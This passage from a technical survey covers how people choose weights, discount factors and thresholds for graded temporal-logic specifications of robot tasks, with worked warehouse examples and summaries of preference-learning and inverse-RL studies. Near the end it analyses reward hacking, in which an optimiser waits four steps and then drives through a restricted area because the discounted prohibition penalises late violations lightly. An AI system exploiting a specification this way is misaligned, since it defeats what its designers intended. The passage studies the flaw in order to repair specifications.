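Swing weighting seems to help but doesn't remove the problem. Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, found that weights responded more to attribute ranges when people judged swings or trade-offs than when they rated importance directly. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (2001), in *On the Convergence of Multiattribute Weighting Methods*, found that different methods still gave different weights, partly because people choose from a limited set of numbers. If the manager had said 60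 instead of 50, a metre would be worth 15.6 seconds. An analyst should therefore test the neighbouring round numbers before trusting a decision that depends on the exact number given.

Swing weights can also give the wrong result in a graded specification, because they are meant for a sum and "and" takes a minimum. In the sum, the wide route scores ⅔ and the narrow route ⅓, so the manager prefers the wide route. If an engineer uses her exchange rate of 18.7 seconds per metre in a weighted "and", the narrow route scores min(18.7 · 0.5, 20) ≈ 9.3 and the wide route scores min(18.7 · 2, 6) = 6. The robot then takes the narrow route, contrary to the preference the weights came from.

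For a minimum, the analyst has to ask instead which clearance is as worrying as having 10 seconds to spare. If the answer is 1 metre, a metre gets ten times the weight of a second, and the wide route wins by 6 to 5. The manager may find the question strange, since under a minimum extra time never makes up for poor clearance. If she insists that it should, she needs an average or another quality operator.

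Questions about discounts can be concrete in the same way. The analyst asks how many extra steps the robot should take to remove a 20 per cent risk of losing the parcel, rather than asking for λ. If the manager accepts 20 extra steps but not 40, λ lies between about 0.989 and 0.994. As a check, he asks about a 1 per cent risk. With λ in that range, she should accept at most one extra step. If she accepts ten, λ would have to be about 0.999 or higher, so no exponential discount fits both answers.

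This may not be an error. Perhaps a delay of 20 steps doesn't matter to her and one of 40 matters a lot, like the flat top and falling side of the curves in Sucker and colleagues' study. She may also value certainty for its own sake, a common finding in research on choices between gambles. In the first case she needs a different discount function, and in the second an expected score may not describe her preferences at all. The analyst learns this by asking two questions about parcels, and would not have learned it by asking for a discount factor.

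People can also change what they ask for once they see the consequences. In *Improving User Specifications for Robot Behavior through Active Preference Learning* (Wilde, Blidaru and colleagues, 2019), users drew traffic rules, such as one-way roads, slow zones and areas to avoid, on the map of an industrial facility. The robot at first obeyed every rule. The users then compared pairs of routes, some of which broke a rule to save time. Nearly all the users accepted routes that broke rules, and within 20 comparisons the robot's performance had improved by 14 per cent on average.

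In this method, the weight on a rule is the time saving for which breaking it becomes acceptable. People could understand that number, but Wilde and colleagues inferred it from users' choices instead of asking for it. Their result shows that people will often accept breaking a rule they drew as absolute if it saves enough time. It is weaker evidence that the revised rules are what users wanted, because saving time was the only reason they were given for breaking a rule. If the screen had also shown near-collisions with pedestrians, some users might have kept more of their rules.

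*Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) uses concrete examples so that people don't have to work with the logic at all. Its method takes several candidate formulas, for instance from a language model, and generates traces on which the candidates disagree. A person only has to say whether each trace is acceptable. The participants knew essentially no LTL, and they made a median of 13 judgements when there were nine candidates and 8 when there were three.

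Such questions could prevent a missing G, but they can't determine every weight. The request-and-grant weights of ¾ and ⅔ rank single grants identically, so to tell them apart the analyst has to ask about gambles, for example whether a guaranteed short grant is better than a 70 per cent chance of a full one.

### Disagreement between stakeholders

Two managers may each know exactly what they want and still give different numbers. Asking each manager again, or averaging each one's answers, reduces error but doesn't resolve their disagreement. Experts on the social discount rate differ partly for ethical reasons, and in surveys of acceptable road risk, some limits are acceptable to only half of the participants.

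It isn't always obvious whether stakeholders disagree because their values conflict or because they haven't seen the consequences of their choices. In Wilde and colleagues' study, the users' rules varied widely at first and became more similar after the comparisons. Some of the original variation therefore probably came from not seeing the rules' drawbacks, and an analyst who treated it all as a conflict of values would have arranged a negotiation too early. It is sensible to show stakeholders the consequences first and then see how much disagreement is left.

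Averaging stakeholders' numbers is a poor way to settle the remaining disagreements, because the result depends heavily on which quantity is averaged. Under the loading-bay formula, the robot waits for about one half-life. If one manager's λ is 0.9 and the other's is 0.999, they want the robot to wait 7 steps and 693 steps. Averaging the two λs gives 0.9495, which makes the robot wait 13 steps, close to the first manager's preference. Averaging the waiting times instead gives 350 steps.

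The managers would do better to argue about the waiting time itself, because both can see what a compromise would mean. If they still disagree, someone needs the authority to decide. The loading bay may serve both drivers who want to leave and customers whose parcels are late, and neither group's discount factor determines how much the other group should count.

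## Can the numbers be learned from comparisons or behaviour instead?

A manager who can't say how many seconds a metre of clearance is worth can still watch two runs of the robot and say which she prefers. If an algorithm can find numbers that reproduce her choices, nobody has to state them. Her choices may be biased, as stated numbers are, but they concern runs she can see. Even perfect choices may not be enough to identify the numbers, because very different numbers can fit them equally well.

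### Fitting weights to choices

In Karagulle and colleagues' method for weighted signal temporal logic, an expert writes the formula and leaves its weights blank, and a user compares pairs of traces. A solver then searches for positive weights that give the preferred trace in each pair the higher score. If no weights fit every pair, it searches for weights that fit as many as possible. The user can also rank several traces at once, and a ranking of ten traces counts as 45 pairs.

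The search is hard because the weights of nested operators are multiplied together. If "always stay clear" has weight u, step 7 inside it has weight v, and the robot's margin at that step is r, then the step contributes u·v·r, with both u and v unknown. The group's first method tried random weights or improved them incrementally, and neither is certain to find the best fit. In November 2025, Karagulle and colleagues published a method that removes the products in two stages.

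The first stage, *structural pruning*, drops the parts of a formula that cannot affect a trace's score. In one of their examples, a signal has to lie between 0 and 5 at some step from 3 to 5. Its values at those steps are −1, 4 and 2, which give margins of −1, 1 and 2. "Eventually" takes the largest weighted margin. Positive weights don't change a margin's sign, so the −1 can never become the largest and the solver can ignore step 3. If a trace violates the whole formula, the solver drops the positive parts instead. After pruning, all the margins left for a trace have the same sign.

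The second stage takes logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

log(u·v·r) = log u + log v + log r.

The margin r is known, so the unknowns log u and log v are now only added. Logarithms preserve order, so the same part still supplies each minimum or maximum. (For negative margins, the method uses absolute values and swaps minimum and maximum.) The result is a *mixed-integer linear programme*, a problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers, here used to record choices such as which part supplies a minimum. Given enough time, standard solvers can find the best solution and prove that it is the best.

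The method also accepts demonstrations. The solver then looks for weights that give the demonstrated traces a high total score. The logarithm seems less harmless here than with comparisons, which need only the order of the scores. Weights that maximise the sum of the logarithms may not maximise the sum of the scores.

### Why a safe trace always outranks an unsafe one

By the soundness theorem, no choice of weights can give an unsafe trace a value above 0 or a safe trace a value below 0, so the user's answers cannot make the fitted formula rank an unsafe trace above a safe one. If a driver prefers a rolling stop to a full one, the solver counts that answer as an error.

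Scores of exactly 0 need special treatment. A formula expresses a full stop as "speed at least 0 and at most 0". The smaller of these two margins is never above 0, so every legal stop would score 0 and no weights could rank one above another. Karagulle and colleagues replace the speed condition with a signal that is +∞ when the car has stopped and −∞ otherwise, so the rest of the formula, such as the distance to the stop line, determines the score of a legal stop.

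The guarantee depends on how good the expert's formula is, and it covers single traces, not averages. Suppose one policy always keeps the robot 0.4 metres clear of the restricted area. Another keeps it 0.6 metres clear nine times out of ten and otherwise lets it stray 0.2 metres inside. The average margins are 0.4 and 0.52 metres, so a planner that maximises expected robustness chooses the second policy, even though it is unsafe one time in ten.

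### How well do fitted weights predict choices?

In their driving study, Karagulle and colleagues asked eight people to compare simulated cars approaching a stop sign or a pedestrian crossing. Each person judged fifty pairs per scenario, and every car obeyed the rules. The researchers fitted weights to 35 of the pairs and tested them on the other 15, repeating this with ten random splits. For comparison, they trained two models without any formula. One was a Bradley–Terry model, which treats the probability of choosing an option as a function of the difference in scores, and the other was a support vector machine, a standard classifier. These are the shares of test pairs that each method predicted correctly:

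| Method | Stop sign | Pedestrian crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted formula, best of 1,000 random draws | 77.0% | 91.4% |
| Bradley–Terry | 75.7% | 88.4% |
| Support vector machine | 76.7% | 88.7% |

With eight participants, differences of one to three points mean little. The methods differed much more on safety. For one participant, the researchers tested pairs of one legal and one illegal approach to the stop sign. When trained only on legal driving, the Bradley–Terry model ranked the legal approach higher in 40 per cent of pairs, and the support vector machine did so in 31 per cent. After training on fifty legal–illegal pairs as well, they reached 87 and 100 per cent respectively. The weighted formula gets 100 per cent by construction, without needing any examples of illegal driving.

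Participants answered the stop-sign questions twice, and every method was less accurate for people whose answers were less consistent. Some of the remaining error therefore probably comes from inconsistent answers rather than from the formula.

No one has tested the newer method with human preferences of this kind. In their experiment, Karagulle and colleagues considered a robot that must visit one of two regions within ten seconds and a third within the next ten, while avoiding an unsafe square. They generated ten trajectories from random weights, grouped them into five pairs and assigned a preference to each pair. Reversing one of the five preferences changed the robot's path under the fitted weights, and reversing all five changed it again. They take this as evidence that the method responds to small changes in preferences, but it also means that one mistaken answer could change the robot's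 path.

The other experiment used Formula 1 results. The formula had five parts, covering starting position, lap times, gaps to the car in front, pit stops and laps completed. The researchers fitted its weights to the finishing orders at Monza in 2021, 2022 and 2024 and tested them on the 2025 race. The solver started from the best of 10,000 random draws and stopped after four hours, so even here the best fit was not guaranteed. This table gives the share of pairs of cars in the right order, with averages over 1,000 repetitions for the random method:

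| Cars included | Method | Earlier races | 2025 race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishers only | Random draws | 86.7% | 82.5% |
| Finishers only | Solver | 92.9% | 81.7% |
| All | Random draws | 81.2% | 78.8% |
| All | Solver | 85.3% | 85.3% |

The solver always fitted the earlier races better than random draws did, but it predicted the new race better only when cars that failed to start or finish were included. When the researchers included all cars but left lap times out of the formula, the solver was 90.2 per cent accurate on the earlier races and 64.7 per cent accurate on the new one, where random draws were 78.9 per cent accurate. A better fit to known choices therefore doesn't reliably indicate better numbers, though a single test race is weak evidence either way.

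The fitted weights also changed with the data. Among finishers, Karagulle and colleagues found that starting position was the most important part of the formula and laps completed the least. With all the cars included, lap times came first, laps completed second and starting position third. That makes sense for races, since a car that breaks down completes fewer laps. But a warehouse manager who compares only successful runs might likewise end up with a very low weight on whatever causes failures. It also isn't obvious how to read importance from the weights, because they depend on how the researchers rescaled every quantity to each year's range, and because a heavier weight in this version of the logic makes a satisfied requirement less likely to determine the score.

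### Two choices and many weights

Suppose the formula asks the robot to keep clear of the shelves and arrive before its deadline, and the score is the smaller of the two weighted margins. Only the ratio of the weights affects the ranking, so the weight of a second can be 1 and the weight of a metre k. The manager makes two choices:

- She prefers the wide route, with 2 metres of clearance and 6 seconds to spare, to the narrow route, with 0.5 metres and 20 seconds. This holds for every k below 12.
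- She prefers a route with 0.5 metres and 12 seconds to one with 1 metre and 3 seconds. This holds for every k above 6.

Any k between 6 and 12 fits both choices perfectly. But these weights disagree about other routes, for example about whether the narrow route is better than an outer route with 3 metres and 4 seconds:

| Value of a metre | Narrow route | Outer route | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
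| 7 seconds | 3.5 | 4 | Outer |
| 9 seconds | 4.5 | 4 | Narrow |
| 11 seconds | 5.5 | 4 | Narrow |

Something other than the manager's choices has to determine k. It might be the order in which the solver searches. A common alternative is to penalise large weights. If every weight must also be at least some small minimum, the smallest weights that fit the manager's choices have k just above 6, and the robot takes the outer route. If an engineer records clearance in centimetres instead, the same range becomes 0.06 to 0.12 seconds per centimetre. The smallest weights then have k just below 0.12, which is 12 seconds per metre, and the robot takes the narrow route.

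Another way is to look for weights that clearly separate the scores of the two traces in each pair. In the driving study, Karagulle and colleagues required the two scores to differ by at least 5 per cent of the range of all scores. In the manager's two comparisons, the gaps are 6 − k/2 and k/2 − 3, and the smaller gap is largest at k = 9. This choice is more sensible because small measurement errors are less likely to reverse her preferences. But it still reflects caution about errors rather than anything she has said about the value of a metre.

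How consistently she chooses could supply the missing information. Suppose she answers each question many times, preferring the wide route 75 per cent of the time in one pair and the 12-second route 90 per cent of the time in the other. Under a Bradley–Terry model, the gaps in score are proportional to log 3 and log 9, so the second gap is twice the first, which gives k = 10. This value depends on the assumption that people's choices vary exactly as the model describes.

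It may be simpler to ask the manager another question, one whose answer differs across the remaining weights. Asking her to compare the narrow and outer routes splits the range at k = 8. Choosing questions well also saves effort, since Karagulle and colleagues found that comparing even fifty pairs could be overwhelming. She can stop once every remaining weight leads to the same route, without settling on a value of k.

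### Learning an order without numbers

A learner can also avoid weights. Rahmani and Fu (2025), in *Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons*, infer a person's goals and how she ranks them. Their *preference automaton* reads a trace event by event and ends in a state that has a rank. The ranks need not be totally ordered, so two traces can be incomparable.

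Their example is a robot bee that pollinates tulips, daisies and orchids. The best outcome is to pollinate tulips first and then at least one other type. The worst is to pollinate nothing, or only daisies, or only orchids. Two outcomes fall in between, and the supervisor does not rank them against each other: pollinating two types without starting with tulips, and pollinating only tulips. The ranking uses no weights, and the supervisor doesn't have to write a formula.

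The learner starts with a tree of every prefix of every trace in the data. It then merges states, rejecting any merge that would give the same rank to traces that the supervisor ranks differently. Rahmani and Fu prove that deciding whether an automaton with at most a given number of states fits arbitrary data is NP-complete, so probably no efficient algorithm always solves this problem. But their algorithm efficiently finds the smallest correct automaton if the data are *characteristic*. This means the traces must cover every transition and state, and the comparisons must distinguish any two states that should remain separate and together determine how all the traces in the data rank against each other.

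Learning from comparisons takes a lot of data. In the bee example, the researchers generated 200 random traces and compared each with half of the others, which required about 10,000 comparisons. The algorithm then recovered the correct automaton in 9 of 10 attempts. With 50 traces, it succeeded in 1 of 10. A computer generated the answers to these comparisons from the true automaton, without errors. A person who finds fifty pairs tiring would not answer 10,000, and if she did, some of her answers would contradict others.

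In the weighted method, the expert's formula replaces most of this data, so a few dozen comparisons can be useful. But the method can't learn a goal that the expert left out of the formula.

### Optimal behaviour does not reveal the discount

Instead of asking the manager to compare runs, an algorithm could watch how she drives the robot herself and infer what she values. For discount factors, this runs into a basic obstacle. The proof in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* that a designer can undo a change of discount gives an explicit recipe. Let V(s) be the optimal value of state s under the old reward and discount factor. For any new factor γ* between 0 and 1, define

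R′(s) = V(s) − γ* · max E[V(s′)],

where the maximum is over actions and E averages over the next state s′. The reward for being in a state is therefore its old value minus the discounted value of the best that can follow. Adding the discounted future back gives V(s) again, so every state keeps its value, and the same actions remain optimal.

Suppose the robot starts in a hall. It can go to a locker, worth 0.6, or through a corridor to the depot, worth 1, and the task ends at either place. With γ = 0.9, the corridor has value 0.9 · 1 = 0.9, which is more than 0.6, so the robot goes to the depot. With γ = 0.5 and the same rewards, the corridor would be worth only 0.5 and the robot would use the locker. The recipe makes up the difference by paying the robot for being in the corridor:

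| State | Reward for γ = 0.9 | Reward for γ = 0.5 | Value in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | 0 | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| Corridor | 0 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Locker | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Depot | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Someone who watches the robot walk past the locker cannot tell whether it is patient, or is impatient and has a preference for corridors. More observations of optimal behaviour in the same building don't help, because a patient robot and an impatient one with that preference choose the same action in every state.

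Comparisons of suboptimal runs can help, because the recipe preserves only the values of optimal behaviour. A run to the locker is worth 0.9 · 0.6 = 0.54 to the patient robot and 0.36 + 0.5 · 0.6 = 0.66 to the impatient one. A gamble with a 75 per cent chance of a run to the depot, and otherwise no run, is worth about 0.61 to both, so the patient robot would prefer the gamble and the impatient one would prefer the run to the locker.

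### What a wrong discount does to the inferred reward

If any discount factor can explain the behaviour, the behaviour cannot show which one is correct. *Inverse reinforcement learning*, the field that infers rewards from behaviour, usually assumes a standard value such as 0.99 and infers only the rewards. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that common versions of this approach have no tolerance for error in the assumed discount.

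Their theorem uses *potential shaping*, a way to change rewards without changing behaviour. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state, and replace the reward for moving from s to s′ with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

Entering a state adds γ times its Φ to the agent's reward, and leaving it one step later subtracts the full Φ, which discounting by γ reduces to the same amount. All the Φ terms therefore cancel except the Φ of the starting state, which is the same for every policy.

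The theorem covers any model of behaviour whose predictions stay the same under potential shaping with the model's own discount factor. These include models of agents that act optimally and several models of agents that make random errors. The environment must have at least one state where different actions lead to different next states, and the learner must allow any reward on transitions. Under these conditions, if there is any error in the assumed discount factor, some behaviour will lead the learner to accept a reward whose optimal policies differ from those of the true reward.

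Suppose the robot can pass through room A or room B, with one step to enter and one to leave. Its true reward is 0.5 for entering B and nothing for A, and its discount factor is 0.9, so it takes B. An observer assumes a discount factor of 0.89 and infers that entering B pays 0.5, entering A costs 89 and leaving A pays 100. At 0.89, going through A is worth −89 + 0.89 · 100 = 0, which is less than the 0.5 for B, so the inferred reward explains the robot's choice. At the true factor of 0.9, going through A is worth −89 + 90 = 1, so a robot with the inferred reward would take A.

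Few algorithms would return such an odd reward. If the shaping were a tenth as large, A would be worth only 0.1 and the robot would still take B. The theorem concerns the worst case, and an algorithm that favours small rewards may often work well even if its discount is slightly wrong. But then its result depends on that preference as well as on the behaviour, as the value of k did in the warehouse example.

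The theorem also assumes that the learner may choose any reward. A graded formula allows much less freedom, since F_λ depot cannot include a Φ or a reward in the corridor. If the formula is right, behaviour can therefore give some information about λ. If the operator in the earlier example takes the sure route, accepting 8 extra steps to remove a 20 per cent risk, her λ is above 0.9725. If she refuses 10 extra steps to remove a 5 per cent risk elsewhere in the warehouse, it is below about 0.995. Together, these choices put the half-life between about 25 and 135 steps, which may or may not be precise enough for the next decision.

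### Data from several environments

The second choice helped because it posed a different trade-off. When the rewards are unknown, changing the environment can also help. R′ depends on the next-state probabilities, so a reward that makes the discount impossible to identify in one building may not do so in another.

Suppose the two robots from the corridor example move to a building where the door from the corridor to the depot has only a 10 per cent chance of opening at each step, and a robot that enters the corridor has to wait there. The corridor is now worth about 0.47 to the patient robot, which has γ = 0.9, so it uses the locker. The impatient robot still earns 0.4 for every step in the corridor, which makes the corridor worth about 0.82 to it, so it goes there and waits, and a single observation in the new building is enough to distinguish the two.

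Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove more generally that if an agent chooses at random but favours better actions, its behaviour in sufficiently different environments can determine its reward up to a constant. The observer has to know the discount factor already, so the result doesn't directly solve the problem of finding it. The agent must also have the same reward in every environment. An operator who drives more cautiously in a building with visitors may have a different reward there, and an algorithm that assumes otherwise could attribute her caution to patience.

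Varied environments also aren't enough if they all offer the same kind of choice. When the goal is to reach the depot or the locker, with a discount for delay, and arrival is guaranteed, the operator's choices fit a discount factor of 0.9 and a locker weight of 0.6 exactly as well as the earlier alternative, 0.81 and 0.36. The data must include choices involving risk to separate the discount from the weight. If she prefers the locker now to a 50 per cent chance of the depot now and otherwise nothing, the locker's weight is above 0.5, which rules out 0.36.

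### Checking chosen numbers against a person's rankings

Comparisons can also serve as a test of numbers that someone has chosen by hand. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, use a coefficient that measures how well a reward function and a discount factor together reproduce a person's preferences between pairs of trajectories. With P pairs in the same order, Q pairs in the opposite order, X₀ pairs tied only under the reward and Y₀ pairs tied only for the person, it is

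(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀)).

The coefficient is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement. If the numbers order 12 of 15 pairs as a person does and 3 the opposite way, the coefficient is (12 − 3)/15 = 0.6. A specifier could calculate it for a graded formula by using satisfaction values in place of total rewards.

To see whether the coefficient helps people, the researchers asked 11 reinforcement learning practitioners to choose eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft should land on a pad. The participants had to reproduce the preferences of an expert, a role played by one of the researchers. They saw 15 pairs of video clips and the expert's choice for each pair. Each time they changed the weights, all participants saw the total rewards of both trajectories in each pair, and six also saw the coefficient. The researchers then trained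 agents with each participant's final weights.

| | With the coefficient | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 6 | 5 |
| Average share of successful landings | 0.63 (standard error 0.18) | 0.20 (standard error 0.20) |
| Average number of weight adjustments | 44 | 50 |

The difference in landings was statistically significant (p = 0.042), and the group with the coefficient reported about 30 per cent less mental workload. The results are encouraging, especially since the other group could have worked out the same agreement from the totals on their screens. But the groups were tiny and the standard errors are large, so the true benefit could be much smaller. Participants were also matching another person's choices, so the study doesn't show that the coefficient helps people discover their own preferences.

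Because choosing weights was still laborious, Muslimani and colleagues also trained reward models to maximise a smooth version of the coefficient. In Lunar Lander and two simulated robot tasks, these models did as well as or better than models trained with the usual method, based on Bradley–Terry. The researchers also considered the case where the answers contain no errors and some reward in the model's range fits them all. They proved that, in the limit where the smooth version becomes the exact coefficient, the best rewards are exactly those that order every pair correctly. All of these rewards score equally well, just as every k between 6 and 12 fitted the manager's two choices equally well.

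Even a perfect coefficient can be uninformative about a discount factor. If the only goal is F_λ depot and the manager always prefers the earlier of two deliveries, every λ between 0 and 1 reproduces all her choices, for a coefficient of 1. But the robot takes the risky route when λ = 0.97 and the sure one when λ = 0.98. Testing λ requires some pairs in which she chooses between a fast delivery that might fail and a slower one that won't.

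## Do graded logics solve reward design or move the difficulty?

Researchers turned to temporal logic largely because reward numbers are hard to choose. Alur and colleagues call reward design tedious and error-prone, and warn of *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward through behaviour that its designer didn't want. Bozkurt and colleagues say it is hard to assign a meaningful penalty to harm. Plain LTL avoids these numbers because a trace either satisfies a formula or doesn't.

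Graded logics bring numbers back, so a sceptic could say that they only move the difficulty of reward design into a less familiar notation. A specifier who couldn't decide how heavily to penalise entering the restricted area now has to choose a discount factor, a weight and perhaps a threshold. As with the penalty, the best behaviour depends on these numbers, people struggle to state them, and comparisons often leave them undetermined.

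A theorem by Alur and colleagues supports the view that graded logics only move the difficulty of reward design. If all the temporal operators in a formula share one discount factor λ, there is a reward machine whose total discounted reward equals the formula's satisfaction value on every trace. Writing such a formula therefore also defines a reward function.

### From a formula to rewards

The construction uses the fact that a reward of 1 − λ at every step, discounted by λ, sums to 1. For F_λ depot, the machine outputs a reward of 0 until the robot reaches the depot and 1 − λ at every step from then on. If the robot arrives at step n, the total discounted reward is λ^n, which is the formula's value in the logic.

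The construction negates a formula by replacing every reward c with (1 − λ) − c. The machine for G_λ ¬restricted therefore gives a reward of 1 − λ at every step until the robot enters the restricted area, and 0 from then on. If the robot enters at step m, the discounted total is 1 − λ^m.

For "and", the combined machine runs both machines and keeps its own running total equal to the smaller of theirs. These are the payments for the shortcut from the first section, which enters the restricted area at step 2 and reaches the depot at step 3, with λ = 0.9:

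| Step | Depot machine | Restricted-area machine | Combined machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 (enters the area) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 (reaches the depot) | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.087 |
| 6 onwards | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Discounted total | 0.729 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

The unusual reward at step 5 brings the discounted total to its required final value of 0.19. Before that step, the total is 0.0515 short. A reward at step 5 is multiplied by 0.9^5 ≈ 0.590, so it must be 0.0515/0.590 ≈ 0.087. Alur and colleagues prove that every reward in such a machine lies between 0 and 1 − λ.

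The reward of 0.087 follows from λ, so nobody has to choose it by hand. At λ = 0.9, the combined machine has more than a hundred states, even though each half needs only two, because it has to track how far one total is ahead of the other. An engineer who set those rewards individually would have to choose hundreds of numbers.

The theorem alone doesn't prove the sceptic right. High-level programming languages are useful even though their programs can be translated into machine code. It matters more whether a formula leaves the designer fewer numbers to choose, or numbers that are easier to get right.

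### Counting the free numbers

Suppose an engineer writes a reward for the same task by hand. The robot gets 1 when it first reaches the depot, which is only a convention, and −c when it first enters the restricted area. A factor γ discounts both. At γ = 0.9 the shortcut has a return of 0.729 − 0.81c and the detour has a return of 0.349, so the detour's return is higher if c is above about 0.47.

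| Specification | Numbers to choose |
|---|---|
| Hand-written reward | c and γ |
| Formula with one discount factor | λ |
| Formula with a discount factor for each operator | λ₁ and λ₂ |
| The same with a weight on one half | λ₁, λ₂ and w |

The formula with one discount factor needs one fewer number than the hand-written reward. But taking the plain minimum of two scores with the same λ still sets an exchange rate between trespassing and delay for the specifier. At λ = 0.9, entering the restricted area at step 2 is about as bad as arriving at the depot at step 16. At λ = 0.8, it is about as bad as arriving at step 5. This rate doesn't appear in the formula, and the specifier may never work it out.

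If the designer disagrees with the exchange rate built into a single λ, she can add a second discount factor or a weight, but then she must again choose two or three numbers. With two discount factors, the translation theorem also no longer applies. A single λ therefore saves her a decision only if its built-in exchange rate suits the task.

### What a formula still contributes

Choosing the numbers is only part of the difficulty of reward design. Suppose the robot must fetch a parcel from a shelf and take it to the depot. A reward that depends only on the robot's position cannot distinguish arriving with the parcel from arriving without it. An engineer can add memory by hand, but might then reward every visit to the shelf, so the robot keeps going back there. The formula F(shelf ∧ F depot) specifies the order of events, and translating it into a state machine supplies the memory.

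This is an advantage over a hand-written reward, probably the biggest one for tasks with many stages. But it comes from temporal logic and doesn't require grades, since plain LTL has it too. Specifiers can also get the structure wrong, and in Greenman and colleagues' experiments some students and researchers left out a G.

Each number in a graded formula has a local meaning, as a defender can point out, but its effect on behaviour depends on the other numbers. In F_λ₁ depot ∧ G_λ₂ ¬restricted, λ₁ concerns only the delivery and λ₂ only the restricted area, so a manager can think of each as a half-life. With λ₂ = 0.9, the shortcut scores at most 0.19 whatever λ₁ is, while the detour scores λ₁^10. The detour therefore scores lower than the shortcut once λ₁ falls below about 0.847, which is a half-life of 4.2 steps. If the warehouse starts to handle more perishable parcels and someone lowers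 λ₁ below this value to match, the robot starts to drive through the restricted area even though λ₂ has not changed.

Guarantees that hold for every choice of numbers are a better argument for graded logic. The soundness theorem for weighted signal temporal logic is one example. Another is that under a plain "always", a trace that enters the restricted area scores 0 whatever λ is. The hand-written reward above has no such guarantee, since the shortcut earns more reward whenever c is too small. A specifier who is unsure about her numbers can therefore at least prevent a bad choice from rewarding a violation, although a planner that maximises an average may still choose a plan with a small risk of violation.

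A reviewer can also vary the few named numbers in a formula and watch for breakpoints, but this works equally well for a hand-written reward with two numbers. The formula has an advantage only when the alternative is a large reward machine or a long program, and only if the reviewer understands the formula. In the experiments on checking specifications, people often didn't understand the formulas.

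### Waiting in order to break a rule

Discounting a prohibition can create a form of reward hacking that the simple hand-written reward doesn't have. Suppose the robot starts next to the restricted area, and the specification is F_λ depot ∧ G_λ ¬restricted with λ = 0.9. The route around the area reaches the depot at step 20. The route through it enters the area at step 1 and reaches the depot at step 5.

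| Behaviour | Enters area | Reaches depot | G_λ ¬restricted | F_λ depot | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean route | never | 20 | 1 | 0.122 | 0.122 |
| Cross at once | 1 | 5 | 0.100 | 0.590 | 0.100 |
| Wait 2 steps, then cross | 3 | 7 | 0.271 | 0.478 | 0.271 |
| Wait 4 steps, then cross | 5 | 9 | 0.410 | 0.387 | 0.387 |
| Wait 6 steps, then cross | 7 | 11 | 0.522 | 0.314 | 0.314 |

The best policy is to stand still for four steps and then drive through the restricted area. The wait delays the parcel and makes nobody safer, but it makes the violation late enough that the formula penalises it only lightly. An engineer who tested the formula only on the obvious violation, crossing at once, would see that it scores less than the clean route and might conclude that the prohibition works, but an optimiser would also try crossing later.

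With the hand-written reward, waiting k steps before crossing multiplies both the reward for delivery and the penalty by 0.9^k. If crossing at once gives a lower return than the clean route, crossing later does too. Waiting helps under the formula because a delay lowers the delivery score but raises the other score, and the formula takes the smaller of the two.

If the robot hasn't delivered by step 7, the reward machine stops tracking the restricted area, because any delivery from then on is worth less than the score for having stayed out so far. After that, the robot can enter the area without penalty. If it delivers at step 3, it can enter without penalty from step 13.

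A higher λ only moves the problem to longer routes. At λ = 0.99, a clean route of 20 steps wins easily with a score of 0.818, but one of 72 steps or more scores less than standing still for 66 steps and then crossing, which scores about 0.490. In general, breaking the rule scores higher whenever the clean route takes longer than about one half-life.

Giving the prohibition its own discount factor of 0.999 fixes the example, because the best late crossing then scores about 0.03, compared with 0.122 for the clean route. But the specifier now has to choose a second discount factor, and can no longer be sure that an optimal policy with finite memory exists.

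The more reliable repair is a plain "always", under which every crossing scores 0, but the formula then no longer translates into a reward machine with discounted rewards. Suppose the robot delivers at step 3, for a score of 0.729, and enters the restricted area at step 100. A penalty at step 100 is multiplied by 0.9^100, so it would have to be about 27,000 to cancel the 0.729. At step 200 it would have to be about a billion. Repeating the penalty at every later step doesn't help much, since at λ = 0.9 the discounted total is only ten times the first penalty. A finite machine has a largest penalty, so it cannot enforce "never" at every future step. Alur and colleagues' theorem therefore applies only to formulas that don't require a strict "never".

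The discounted "always" is sometimes appropriate. When failure is unavoidable, a discounted formula gives higher values to traces that delay it longer, which Alur and colleagues consider desirable. This ranking is right for a robot that has to keep a leaking tank above its minimum level, but wrong for a rule that the robot is able to keep.

Adalat and Belardinelli rely instead on a fixed penalty, ζ, which their monitor gives at every step after a safety violation. They intend to prevent an agent from recovering to a positive return after an unsafe act such as running a red light. Whether the agent can recover depends on ζ and on when the violation happens. Suppose an episode has 100 steps, the agent earns 1 for each safe step, and nothing is discounted. If the agent stays safe for 90 steps and then breaks the rule, it keeps 90 points when ζ = 0, and ζ would have to be −9 to bring the total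 down to 0. If it breaks the rule at the last step, ζ would have to be −99. The specifier has to work out the penalty from the episode length, much as she would for a hand-written reward.

### Does plain LTL escape the problem?

Plain LTL has no quality weights, and a single occurrence violates a "never" requirement, however late it comes. But learning algorithms for LTL usually introduce a discount factor γ, and the theorems showing that a suitable γ exists don't give its value.

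Shao could test his choice of γ in the learning algorithm with a model checker, because the probability that a policy satisfies the formula doesn't depend on γ. If γ is too low, the check can show that another policy is more likely to satisfy the formula. The λ in a formula can't be tested this way, because changing λ changes what counts as a better policy.

Some of the other numbers in Shao's method are easier to choose. A counter records how many accepting states the agent has visited, up to a limit K, and the reward for each visit may depend on the counter. To encourage exploration, Shao made the reward grow in proportion to the counter, with K = 10 in two tasks and K = 5 in the third. His theorem covers any positive rewards below the bound U, so the rewards don't need exact values. Once U and γ suit the environment, these choices affect how fast the agent learns but not which policy is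 best. In his tests, the value of K changed performance only slightly, and an even lower U of 0.01 did no harm.

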